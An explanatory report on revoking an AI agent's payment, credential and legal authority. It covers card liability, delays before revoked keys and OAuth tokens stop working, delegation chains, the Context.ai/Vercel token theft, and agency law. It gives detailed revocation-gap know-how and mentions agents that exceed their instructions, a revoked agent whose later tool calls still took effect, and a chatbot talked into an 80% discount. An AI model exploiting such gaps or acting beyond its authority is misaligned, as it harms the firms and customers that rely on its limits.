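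The CFPB's comments give cardholders another argument against liability for online orders. If someone without authority orders goods using only the card number and other details printed on the card, the issuer cannot hold the cardholder liable, because it provided no way to identify the user. The argument fails if the agent had authority, including apparent authority, but the Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card issuer must prove that authority.

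The table shows who would probably pay the $300, assuming that the law treats the AI agent like a person who received the card and that the customer got no benefit.

| Payment method and approach | Bank not told | Bank told on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card, Regulation E | Consumer | Bank, apart from any capped share |
| Credit card, CFPB comments | Cardholder | Card issuer |
| Credit card, *Walker* majority | Cardholder | Cardholder, until the cards are back |
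| Business debit card | Depends on the account agreement | Depends on the account agreement |

Under the CFPB's comments, a cardholder can give notice by letter, by phone or in person, and the notice counts even if it never reaches the right employee. It should give the cardholder's name or card number and make clear that unauthorised use has happened or may happen. The bookkeeper should also ask for a new card number, which prevents a dispute about whether the old card was still in circulation.

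### Whether an AI agent "receives" a card

The table's assumption may be wrong. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. If the provider runs the agent, a court could find that the customer furnished the card to the provider. The notice rule would then apply as it does for a co-worker.

But if the program is only the customer's tool, as the Restatement suggests, the customer arguably started the payment. A payment that the customer started cannot be unauthorised under Regulation E, and telling the bank might not change that. This reading would be harsh on a customer who had told the agent to stop while it was still running on the provider's machines, and the case for treating the provider as the payer is much stronger in that situation.

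A token, a number that stands in for the real card number, probably doesn't avoid the problem. The definition of an access device covers any "means of access" the consumer can use to start a transfer, which seems broad enough to include a token. Payments by a hijacked agent are harder to classify. A transfer is unauthorised if the person who starts it got the access device through fraud, but someone who tricks an agent into paying may never see the card details.

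In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association treated this as unsettled and noted that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance. Mondaq's legal commentary *Authorizing Agentic Payments* is stricter, saying that handing over credentials makes the agent's payments presumptively authorised, even when the agent goes beyond its instructions. It adds that credit card customers can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In November 2026 Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents and described the credit card test as untested for them.

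Under terms in force from 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat a request from a customer's AI tool as if it came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the clause as deeming such payments "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a human delegate's transactions count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. The summary of the November terms mentions no such cut-off for AI tools and makes the customer responsible for managing the tools' access. A customer who retires an agent should therefore both notify the bank and remove the agent's access in the bank's settings.

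A clause like this can't settle the matter by itself for a consumer's account, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, does not let consumers waive its protections. It could be much more effective against a business. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents and whether the banks' policies are unfair.

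### Limits built into the payment

Part of the difficulty is that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Payment schemes introduced in 2025 are meant to record the shopper's permission and make it narrower than the one a card number gives.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user allows. A user who won't be present for a purchase can sign one in advance with a price limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry time. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the seller a token with an allowance that specifies the merchant, maximum amount and expiry time. With Stripe's version, the business that issued the token can also revoke it early.

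Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay replace the card number with a token for use by a particular agent. The cardholder can therefore end that agent's permission and keep using the same card for everything else. A bookkeeper who blocks an ordinary card to stop an agent's spending may also interrupt the firm's phone and insurance payments.

If the mandate for the records move allowed one payment of up to $49 to the data-checking seller and expired on day 14, the agent's attempt to subscribe again on day 20 would fail. This would happen even if nobody had notified the bank, so the expiry date protects the firm where the notice rules are weakest.

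If the limit is only $49 per purchase, a malfunctioning agent could buy the same subscription ten times before day 14 and spend $490. The firm should also limit the total spent and the number of purchases where the scheme allows it.

The seller's renewals may also continue after the agent's token expires. The renewal on day 34 fails if the seller has to use the original token for each charge, but it can go through if the seller used the first payment to set up its own standing permission. In both cases, the contract continues until somebody cancels it.

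These limits also cover only payments made through the scheme. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new payment systems, some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. If the records agent had also paid from a cryptocurrency wallet, it could still spend from that wallet after its card token was blocked. The register should therefore record the payment method for each purchase, and the bookkeeper should close every method the agent could use.

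## Revoking keys and tokens

Blocking the card and cancelling the subscription stops the agent from spending the firm's money, but the agent can still use its API key to open the customer records and its cloud sign-in to start servers. Revoking a credential makes it invalid, so services refuse anyone who presents it. How soon they do so depends on how they check credentials, and some keep accepting a revoked credential for an hour.

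### Keys, sessions and service accounts

A service that issues static API keys keeps a list of the valid ones, and deleting a key takes it off the list. Large services hold copies of that list on many servers, which don't all update at once. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured how long deleted keys kept working, on behalf of the security software company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

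The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google told users on the deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests. It first declined to change this, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may now be shorter. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute process and watching the key's traffic until the time is up, which still takes little effort.

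Other credentials stop working much sooner. Leon found a delay of about a minute for Google's newer Gemini keys and about five seconds for service account keys. Another researcher, Eduard Agavriloae, had earlier found a four-second delay on AWS, during which a deleted key could still create new credentials. An intruder who did this would keep access after the original key stopped working, so in an emergency the office manager should list the account's credentials again once the delay has passed.

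A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person. It can have several keys, and deleting one leaves the account and the other keys in place. Programs often exchange a key for a short-lived access token, and on Google Cloud that token still works after the key is deleted unless somebody disables the account.

An AWS user identity can have two access keys at once. *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys*, from Tenable, another security vendor, calls these keys essentially permanent and distinguishes deactivating a key from deleting it. When the ending is planned, it makes sense to deactivate the key first, because the firm can reactivate it if another program turns out to need it. The firm should then delete the key so that an administrator can't switch it back on.

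Cloud session credentials are temporary keys, often valid for an hour. On AWS, deleting the long-lived key that started a session does not end the session. But AWS checks a session's permissions at every request, so an administrator can add a rule that refuses all sessions started before a chosen time, such as 17:00.

| Credential | What revoking it does | Usual delay | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
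| Static API key | The service takes it off its list | Seconds to more than 20 minutes | Other keys, including any that this key created |
| Service account key | The account can no longer sign in with it | About 5 seconds on Google | The account, its other keys, and tokens already issued |
| Cloud session | A rule refuses sessions begun before a set time | Usually short | Whatever can start a new session |
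| Refresh token | The issuer grants no more access tokens for it | Immediate at the issuer | Access tokens already issued |
| Access token | Depends on whether services ask the issuer | None, or until it expires | The refresh token, if nobody revoked it |

### Revoking an OAuth token

OAuth is the standard that lets a program use somebody's account at another service without knowing the password. When the firm's owner clicked "Allow" to connect the agent to the mailbox, the mail service recorded a grant of permission. Its authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, then gave the provider's software an access token and a refresh token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, the internet standard RFC 7009, set out how the software can give them up:

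1. The software sends the token over an encrypted connection to an address that the authorisation server provides for this purpose. It adds its own credentials, and may say which kind of token it is sending.
2. The server checks those credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this software. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The server invalidates the token. Every server that follows the standard must be able to do this for refresh tokens, and should be able to do it for access tokens.
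4. The server may cancel related tokens. After revoking a refresh token, it should also cancel all access tokens from the same grant, if it supports that. After revoking an access token, it may leave the refresh token alone.
5. The server replies with a status code. Code 200 means success. Code 503 means that the server is unavailable, so the software must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

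The server also returns code 200 for a token that was never valid, because an invalid token needs no further action. If a bug cuts off the token's last character, the provider's software may therefore receive a success code while the real token still works. Another possible mistake in step 4 is revoking only the access token, since the refresh token may still be able to replace it.

The firm cannot make this request itself, because the server accepts it only from the software that received the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues let account holders withdraw a grant by other means, and large services usually have a settings page that lists connected applications. The office manager should remove the agent there even if the provider has promised to revoke its tokens.

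### Why access can last until 17:50

Some access tokens are only reference numbers. A service that receives one looks up its permissions with the issuer, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained and carry their permissions, expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, which saves time and keeps the service working when the issuer is offline. But revoking a self-contained token doesn't change its contents, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires.

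Suppose the agent receives a self-contained access token for the mailbox at 16:50, valid for 60 minutes, and the office manager revokes the refresh token at 17:00. The agent cannot get another access token, but it can use the one it has until 17:50:

16:50 + 60 minutes − 17:00 = 50 minutes.

At one email a second, the agent could send 3,000 emails in that time. If the service had issued the token at 16:59, access would last until 17:59, so the firm should plan for the token's full lifetime. If the task is due to end at 17:00, the firm could revoke the refresh token at 16:00 and let the agent finish its work with its last access token. In an emergency, the firm can't wait for the token to expire and has to ask the mail service to suspend the mailbox or block the application.

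### Short lifetimes, constant checks and broadcasts

A service can shorten the delay by issuing shorter-lived tokens, checking every request with the issuer, or having the issuer broadcast each revocation. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten requests a minute to 50 services that share an issuer, and somebody revokes ten tokens an hour.

| Method | Longest delay | Messages an hour | If the link to the issuer fails |
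|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 1,000 renewals | Revoked tokens still expire, but legitimate agents also stop within the hour |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 12,000 renewals | The same happens within five minutes |
| A check on every request | Until the next request | 600,000 checks | The service must refuse everybody or stop checking |
| A broadcast to every service | Usually seconds | 500 notices | A service that misses the notice accepts the token until it expires |

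*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours checking tokens with their issuer, because networks are now nearly everywhere and the extra wait is usually acceptable. It also considers five-minute tokens, which add a wait at each renewal, and a way to revoke any branch of a delegation tree, which adds a wait that grows with the tree's depth. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses tokens that last less than an hour, and its first version has no revocation checks.

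Broadcasting appears to have the lowest overhead in the table, but its failures are the hardest to notice, because no legitimate work stops when a service misses a notice. A sensible design combines broadcasts with short token lifetimes, so that a missed notice matters for only a few minutes. It also requires services to check with the issuer before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting records. The records firm can't impose this design on a mail service, but before connecting the agent, it can ask how long the service's tokens last.

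### A revocation that arrives and changes nothing

A broadcast can also fail after the recipient has confirmed receiving it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways, which decide whether an agent's request may reach a tool (in this test, either a file store or a database). Two others, called receivers, each passed revocations on to four gateways.

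In every trial, the identity software Keycloak ended a session and sent a signed revocation to both receivers. In the fault condition, a firewall rule blocked only the traffic from one receiver to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so Keycloak could correctly record the delivery as successful.

The researchers then sent 225 requests, each of which would create a file or a database entry. The gateways refused them all when the path was intact. With the fault in place, the four uninformed gateways admitted all 112 requests they received, and all 112 took effect. The gateways again refused all 225 after the researchers removed the fault. The results were the same in 30 trials on each of two separately built systems.

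The 112 requests are 49.78% of the total, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as an incident rate, because it reflects how they divided the requests between gateways. The experiment shows what happens when this link breaks but doesn't estimate how often it breaks.

They also ran a live agent on gpt-4.1-mini and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 further calls, also across 20 runs, which produced 145 changes to files or databases. The test was small, with one model and ten tasks, but it shows the failure in an agent that was choosing its own actions.

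A second delivery route might not repair the fault. Keycloak also lets receivers collect revocations at intervals, but a receiver can no longer collect a revocation once it has acknowledged the pushed copy. Liu and colleagues suggest three other fixes: start a repair when a gateway's confirmation is missing, provide a separate source from which revocations can be read, or keep each revocation pending until the gateways have applied it. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways at 20% suppression of the normal path, adding an independent repair route cut wrongly admitted requests to 0.9 per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly read a shared log. At 50% suppression, however, repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.

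### When agents share a sub-agent

An agent can exchange its OAuth token for a new one and give the new one to a sub-agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that the standard for such exchanges does not require a lasting link between the two tokens, so revoking the first may leave the second working. Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, normally revokes a token's child tokens along with it, but it allows orphan tokens, which have no parent. The firm therefore needs to know how each sub-agent got its token.

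Even when the software keeps these links, it has to decide who loses access if two agents have appointed the same sub-agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its authority as long as one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted source. Let G be the whole network of delegations, e the delegation that somebody withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that such a chain can reach. The agents that should lose authority are

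reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "except". In words, they are the agents that a valid chain reached before the withdrawal but not after it.

Suppose A, the trusted source, delegates to B, which converts customer records, and to C, which checks addresses. B and C both delegate to D, which looks for duplicates. At first reach(G), the set of reachable agents, is {A, B, C, D}. If A withdraws its delegation to B, the set becomes {A, C, D}. B loses its authority, and D keeps working for C.

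A simpler method, the tree cascade, cuts off B and everything below it, so D would stop too and C's address checks would lose their duplicate search. Another common method follows delegations only within one company's systems. If A then withdrew its delegation to C as well, and D ran at another company, this method would cut off C but leave D with authority that no longer had a valid source.

At the end of a task, the firm may withdraw A's delegations to B and C at once. Software can easily get this wrong by calculating the effect of each withdrawal separately and combining the results. Each calculation removes only B or only C, because D still has authority through the other agent. The combined result therefore leaves D running, although the two withdrawals have cut both of its chains. The software has to remove both delegations from the network before it calculates which agents remain.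 On randomly generated networks, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups of withdrawals they tried.

To compare the methods on working software, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in the agent framework LangGraph, 20 times each, and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals of authority. The tree cascade was right for 35.7% of the withdrawals. It cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases they selected where that agent still had another valid source of authority. The method confined to one company was right for 49.0% and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary.

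VERA's perfect score means little, because its formula defines the right answer. The repeated runs also produced the same networks, so the 320 cases are far from independent. More usefully, the study found that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority. Such sharing was also common in public LangGraph applications. In the 18 networks the researchers could analyse, the tree cascade would have been wrong for 54.9% of the delegations.

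The formula applies only when any one source of authority is enough. If D may merge two customer records only when both B and C approve, losing B should stop the merging. The calculation also has to run separately for each permission. If B let D merge records and C let it only read them, D should keep only the right to read after losing B. If an intruder controls D, the firm should cut D off completely, even if valid chains still lead to it.

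### Removing the identity as well

Deprovisioning means removing a retired agent's identity as well as its current credentials. It matters most where credentials renew themselves. South describes SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs short-lived identity documents and replaces them automatically, so that the programs don't need static keys. If the office manager cancelled one of these documents, the system could issue another at the next renewal unless somebody deleted the agent's registration.

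Deprovisioning an agent without revoking its keys and tokens can leave some of them working. If the firm deletes the agent's account at 17:00, a one-hour self-contained token issued at 16:50 may still work until 17:50. A key that the agent created at an outside service will also keep working, because that service has no connection to the deleted account.

In a planned shutdown, the firm can revoke each credential in its register and then remove the identity. In an emergency, it should disable the identity and revoke the credentials at the same time, so that an intruder can't create new ones in between. Disabling the identity before deleting it also makes it easier to trace attempts to use old credentials. Google's traffic chart, for example, groups requests from all deleted API keys under one "unknown" label, so it is hard to tell which key somebody is still trying to use.

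### Context.ai and Vercel

An incident in spring 2026 shows how much the timing of revocation matters. In June 2025 the software company Context.ai launched Office Suite, whose AI agents could prepare documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

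In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment to finish retiring Office Suite. By then the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens, but Context.ai learned this only in April, through information from Vercel and its own further investigation.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, which holds work email and documents, and moved from there to the employee's Vercel account and into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. These are stored settings that often include keys and passwords. Both companies published their statements on 19 April, and Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

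Context.ai says the tokens were stolen before the shutdown, so the shutdown could not have prevented the theft. Closing the servers would not have disabled the stolen copies either. The tokens gave access to Google accounts, and Google would accept them from another computer until somebody revoked them or withdrew the grant.

| If somebody had revoked the grant | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Before the theft | The stolen token would have been useless, closing this route into the employee's account |
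| After the theft but before its first use | The same |
| After the attacker entered the Google account | The token would have stopped working, but not any other access the attacker had gained by then |
| After the attacker read customers' settings | The copied keys would still have worked until their owners replaced them |

Neither company gives the day of the theft or of the token's first use. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a security vendor's analysis with a timeline corrected on 21 April, puts both in March and the move into Vercel's systems in March or April. If Context.ai had revoked every user's tokens as soon as it found the intruder, it might have stopped the attack before it reached Vercel's customers, but these dates are too rough to be sure. Revoking the grant as soon as the employee no longer needed the product would have been safer, if that was before March.

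Context.ai held the tokens and could have asked Google to revoke them. The employee could have removed the application in the Google account's settings, and Vercel's administrators could have blocked it for the whole company. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access. Changing the password might not have helped, since OAuth tokens work without it and can remain valid after it changes, as Trend Micro notes.

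Binding a token to a cryptographic key can limit the harm from a theft before anyone discovers it. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, notes that binding makes a stolen token harder to reuse, because the thief also needs the key. This would have helped against Context.ai's intruder only if the company had kept the keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach.

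Vercel told customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, and that before doing so they should replace any exposed secrets at the services that had issued them. This advice may have come late for some customers. Trend Micro cites one who said that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the incident, OpenAI had warned about a leaked key that existed only at Vercel. This is a single public report, and nobody has confirmed how the key leaked.

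### How long stale credentials stay valid

Many credentials keep working long after their owners should have revoked them. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched September 2025 data from about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI and Stripe. These had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months. Most had presumably been usable throughout, because the researchers traced back only credentials that still worked.

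The researchers then emailed the owners and advised them to remove and revoke the credentials. On the sites they reached, the number of credentials still visible fell by half within 14 days, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, or 56% of the original number. Many owners seem to have deleted the key from the page but left it valid, so anyone who had copied it or found an archived version of the page could still use it.

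Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within the 14 days, but only one Telegram credential and one for the link-shortening service Bitly. The totals are approximate because some services blocked the researchers' checks.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports an even slower response. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in public code in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. For those it found in 2025, the figure was 77%. If the groups are comparable, owners who don't revoke a secret in the first year seldom do so later. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but the academic results from websites also show slow responses. The company attributes the delay to teams' fear that replacing a key will interrupt live systems, which is plausible where nobody knows which programs use the key.

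Agents add to the number of such keys. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets exposed in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. All these figures cover leaked credentials, so they can't show how long an ordinary unused key stays valid. But the owner of a key that has not leaked gets no warning email, and so has even less to prompt them to revoke it than the owners in these studies.

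## Telling third parties that the authority has ended

After the firm has revoked every credential, the printing supplier still has the letter from day 3 in which the owner wrote that orders from the agent's mailbox come from the firm. An order could still arrive from that address if somebody forgot to close the mailbox or the agent had scheduled an email for later. The firm might then have to pay for the order, even though the agent no longer had the authority to place it.

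Telling third parties matters because, under § 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority". This lingering apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Similarly, if the owner of a one-person business dies, the end of the agent's authority takes effect against a supplier under § 3.07 only when the supplier has notice of the death.

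### Why the principal bears the loss

If the supplier prints letters for an agent whose authority has ended, the firm and the supplier may both be blameless, but one of them has to bear the cost. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Law of Agency* (1975) gives two reasons why it should be the principal, here the firm. The principal created the risk by appointing the agent and presenting it to others as authorised. The principal also expected to benefit from using an agent, whereas people who deal with agents seldom gain from the arrangement. The report adds a practical reason from the Commission's consultation, which is that business depends on agents, so people who believe they have made a deal need to be able to rely on it.

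The firm can also prevent the loss more easily than the supplier can, because it knows when the task ended and can tell the supplier in one email. Without the rule, the supplier would have to ask every customer before every order whether the sender still acted for them. Notifying outsiders is harder when the agent is an AI, because it may write to hundreds of them in two weeks, and the firm can notify only those it knows about.

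### A debt collector and a tyre buyer

*Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority*, part of an old American textbook by Kixmiller and Spencer, recounts a dispute from South Chicago. In October 1889 Mrs Meeker agreed to sell Mannia a building lot in a Polish settlement for $400. He paid $100 at once and owed the rest in three yearly instalments, and she could take the lot back if he missed one. Her estate agents, Frey and Schlund, employed a Polish speaker, Liebner, to collect such payments, and most people in the settlement knew this.

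The estate agents dismissed Liebner around 1 September 1891 but told nobody, and people still often saw him around their office. On 23 September Mannia paid him $200. Mrs Meeker tried to take back the lot, arguing that the payment didn't count because Liebner no longer had authority to receive it. The court ruled for Mannia. Justice Craig, quoting a treatise on agency, reasoned that people who have dealt with a general agent, or have known of his authority, may presume that it continues until they have notice that it has ended. The presumption doesn't extend to acts outside the agent's former authority.

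Liebner worked for Mrs Meeker's agents, not directly for her, but the payment to him still bound her. A firm could be in the same position with a sub-agent it never chose. Liebner's presence at the office also made his dismissal hard to notice, and a mailbox that still sends replies makes the end of an AI agent's authority hard to notice in much the same way.

The tyre dealer in the Fiji Court of Appeal's *J.V. Kapadia & Company v Suva Motors Ltd* (1974) had less to rely on. Cedric Campbell stopped working for Suva Motors in July 1971. In late September he gave the dealer, Kapadia, several of the company's official order forms and obtained 31 tyres worth $1,946.50. He took them away in a vehicle that didn't belong to the company. There was no evidence that he had bought tyres there before, and Suva Motors had no credit account with the dealer. Kapadia argued that Campbell was well known as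 an employee and that the company had never announced his departure.

The court held that Suva Motors didn't have to pay. Keeping order forms in an office did not amount to telling dealers that anyone who presented one could buy on credit, and the company would not have been liable if a burglar had stolen the forms. Requiring employers to advertise every departure would lead to "an impossible situation in the business world", although special circumstances might sometimes call for a notice.

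The cases differ mainly in what the principal's side had done. Liebner had once been authorized to collect, while Campbell had never been authorized to sign an order, and nobody at Suva Motors had suggested to the dealer that he was. It is less certain whether the law protects people who knew of the agent but had never dealt with him. Kixmiller and Spencer imagine a grocery collector who loses his job in September and starts collecting for himself in January. They would protect a customer who had paid him for a year and also one who knew his job but had never paid him before. The Fiji court might have asked the second customer what the grocery had done to justify her belief that he could still collect. A firm closing down an agent should assume that the law protects both kinds of customer and notify both where it can.

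### When belief stops being reasonable

The third party's belief in the agent's authority has to trace back to the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a man who buys a petrol station's uniform online and poses as an attendant, and who therefore can't bind the station's owner. The third party must also have relied on the authority. In an 1882 speech quoted in Legal Guide's *Deemed Authority*, Lord Blackburn limited the protection to those who "acted upon the faith that the authority continued".

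Even without notice, circumstances can make it unreasonable for the supplier to believe the agent still has authority. If the owner's letter had mentioned a two-week records move, the supplier should wonder whether the arrangement still exists when an order arrives six months later. The supplier should have the same doubt if an agent that has only ever ordered letters suddenly asks for gift cards or delivery to a private address.

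According to Kixmiller and Spencer, a principal probably need not notify third parties when an agent had authority for only one act. If the owner had told the supplier to expect a single order for 2,000 letters, the supplier could hardly have assumed that a second order was authorised. The actual letter set no such limit.

### The UNIDROIT and German rules

UNIDROIT (2016) reaches much the same result in article 2.2.10(1) of its Principles, under which the end of an agent's authority does not affect a third party unless the third party "knew or ought to have known of it". Article 2.2.5(2), reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, protects a third party's belief in an agent's authority only if the principal caused it. There is little case law on what a third party ought to have known. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, from a database of rulings on the Principles,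 lists one case on this point, a 2016 decision by a Paraguayan appeal court.

The German Civil Code ties the end of the outsider's protection to how the outsider learned of the authority. In the official translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, the main rules are:

| How the outsider learned of the authority | What ends the outsider's protection |
|---|---|
| The principal granted it by a declaration to the outsider (§ 170) | The principal notifies the outsider |
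| The principal announced it in an individual notice or a publication (§ 171) | The principal revokes the announcement in the same manner |
| The agent showed a letter of authorisation that the principal had given it (§ 172) | The agent returns the letter, or the principal has it declared invalid |

Under § 173, none of these rules protects an outsider who knows or ought to know that the authority has ended. Under § 175, the agent must return the letter and may not keep it as security for, say, unpaid fees. If the agent doesn't return it, the principal can publish a declaration that the letter is invalid. The declaration takes effect one month after it last appears in the official newspapers.

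The German approach is clearer for the firm, which can undo each announcement in the way it was made, whereas under the Restatement it has to predict what a court would find reasonable. But the duty to return the letter doesn't suit software, since a program can send back a file and keep a copy. The declaration of invalidity is a better model for digital documents, and an issuer can usually change a token's status far faster than a newspaper notice takes effect.

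### Keys, mailboxes and public profiles

An API key shows only technical permission, and it means little to anyone except the service that issued it. But the firm opened the account at the records service, created the key and probably accepted terms about its use. If the firm leaves the key working after day 14, the service has some reason to treat requests made with it as the firm's own. The printing supplier has no such reason, because it has never seen the key.

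A signed digital credential that names the agent and lists its powers is closer to the German letter of authorisation, because the firm makes the statement and the agent only presents it. If the credential shows an expiry date, a third party can't reasonably rely on it after that date.

A stolen key is more like the order forms in Fiji. Section 172 of the German code also covers only a letter that the principal delivered to the agent, so on its wording it would not protect someone who trusted a stolen one. In the United States, however, the firm could be liable under § 2.05 of the Restatement. This rule applies to someone who never presented the actor as authorised but carelessly caused a third party to believe it was, or knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must have relied on the belief to its detriment. A firm that knew about a leaked key and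 left it working for months would be in a weak position.

An email address at the firm's own domain suggests that its user works for the firm, but doesn't by itself show that the user may place orders. A printer might reasonably accept a $100 order from such an address but would normally want confirmation of one for $20,000.

In the letter, the owner went much further and told the supplier that orders from that mailbox come from the firm. The letter identified the address but no particular agent, so the supplier could argue that it covers an order from anyone who gets into the mailbox, including an intruder. A better letter would have specified the agent, the kind of order, a maximum price and an end date.

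A public agent profile is a web page or data file that describes what an agent does and how to reach it. If the firm publishes the profile on its own website and states in it that the agent may place orders, the profile works like a public announcement under § 171. The firm should replace the profile with a dated statement that the agent has retired, because another company's software may have saved the old version and a missing page would not show that the agent has retired.

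If the provider wrote the profile and published it on its own site, the firm can argue that it didn't cause the belief. That argument is weaker if the firm knew about the profile and allowed it to stay up. A Northern Irish judgment published by Judiciary NI quotes the rule in the textbook *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency* that a principal can be liable if it "permits it to be represented" that another person has authority.

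### Can software have apparent authority?

A firm might argue that its program was never an agent in law and so had no authority that could continue after the task ended. *Agency reimagined* (2026), a commentary by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, points out that apparent authority developed when agents were human. The argument has some support in the wording of *Bowstead and Reynolds*, which refers to "another person", and of § 3.05 of the Restatement, which allows "any person" to receive power to act for somebody else.

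On the other view, apparent authority requires only the principal's conduct and the third party's reasonable belief. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts can hold businesses to their chatbots' promises on this basis without treating AI as a legal person. The Restatement offers some support, because § 2.03 lets "an agent or other actor" hold apparent authority. But the drafters may have been thinking of people who are not agents, and elsewhere they described computer programs as instruments.

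The firm would gain little by winning this argument. If the program is only a tool, its order is the firm's own message, and a court would ask how a reasonable supplier would understand that message. A supplier that has the owner's letter would understand the message as an order from the firm. Notice helps the firm on either theory, because a supplier that knows messages from the mailbox no longer come from the firm can't reasonably treat one as the firm's order or as the act of an authorised agent.

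The difference matters more when nobody on the firm's side caused the belief. Kapadia could try to recover the price of the tyres from Campbell, and § 179 of the German code gives an outsider a claim against someone who contracts without authority. A program has no money to pay such a claim, so the outsider would have to find whoever started it.

The chatbot ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't settle the question. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer, that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. According to Hinojosa, he won damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said.

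That ruling concerned careless information from a chatbot in active use. It did not decide that software can hold apparent authority or that a retired agent can bind a company to a new contract. It would still help a customer who relied on wrong information from an old chatbot that a company forgot to remove from its website.

Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday*, another decision from 2024, a US federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The vendor, unlike its software, is a legal person. In March 2026, Thomson Geer still described the case law on AI agents as limited.

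A British dispute from early 2026 might have tested the point, but it seems to have ended without a ruling. According to a social media post recounted by Hinojosa, a customer spent an hour persuading a small company's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Even if the chatbot could have apparent authority, a customer who has to spend an hour talking it into a discount has good reason to doubt that the business agreed to it.

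### Whether a third party has to check

A third party might deal with a firm's agent without checking the status of its signed credential online, even though it could have. English courts don't require third parties to investigate every agent. *Tacking fraud* (Bergson, 2026) discusses *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), in which the Court of Appeal held that a third party relying on apparent authority needs to make inquiries only if it has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. Lord Sumption had said in a Hong Kong case in 2023 that there is "no general obligation spontaneously to inquire into an agent's authority".

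Publishing the information may not be enough either. In a case about government bonds, Ukraine argued that its finance minister had lacked authority because the bonds exceeded a borrowing limit in a published budget law. The UK Supreme Court held that the bondholders' trustee didn't have to be treated as knowing the limit. The test was whether a reasonable person in the trustee's position would have made inquiries that revealed it, and the court decided that such a person would not have. By analogy, publishing a list of revoked credentials on the internet doesn't give notice to everyone who could have read it.

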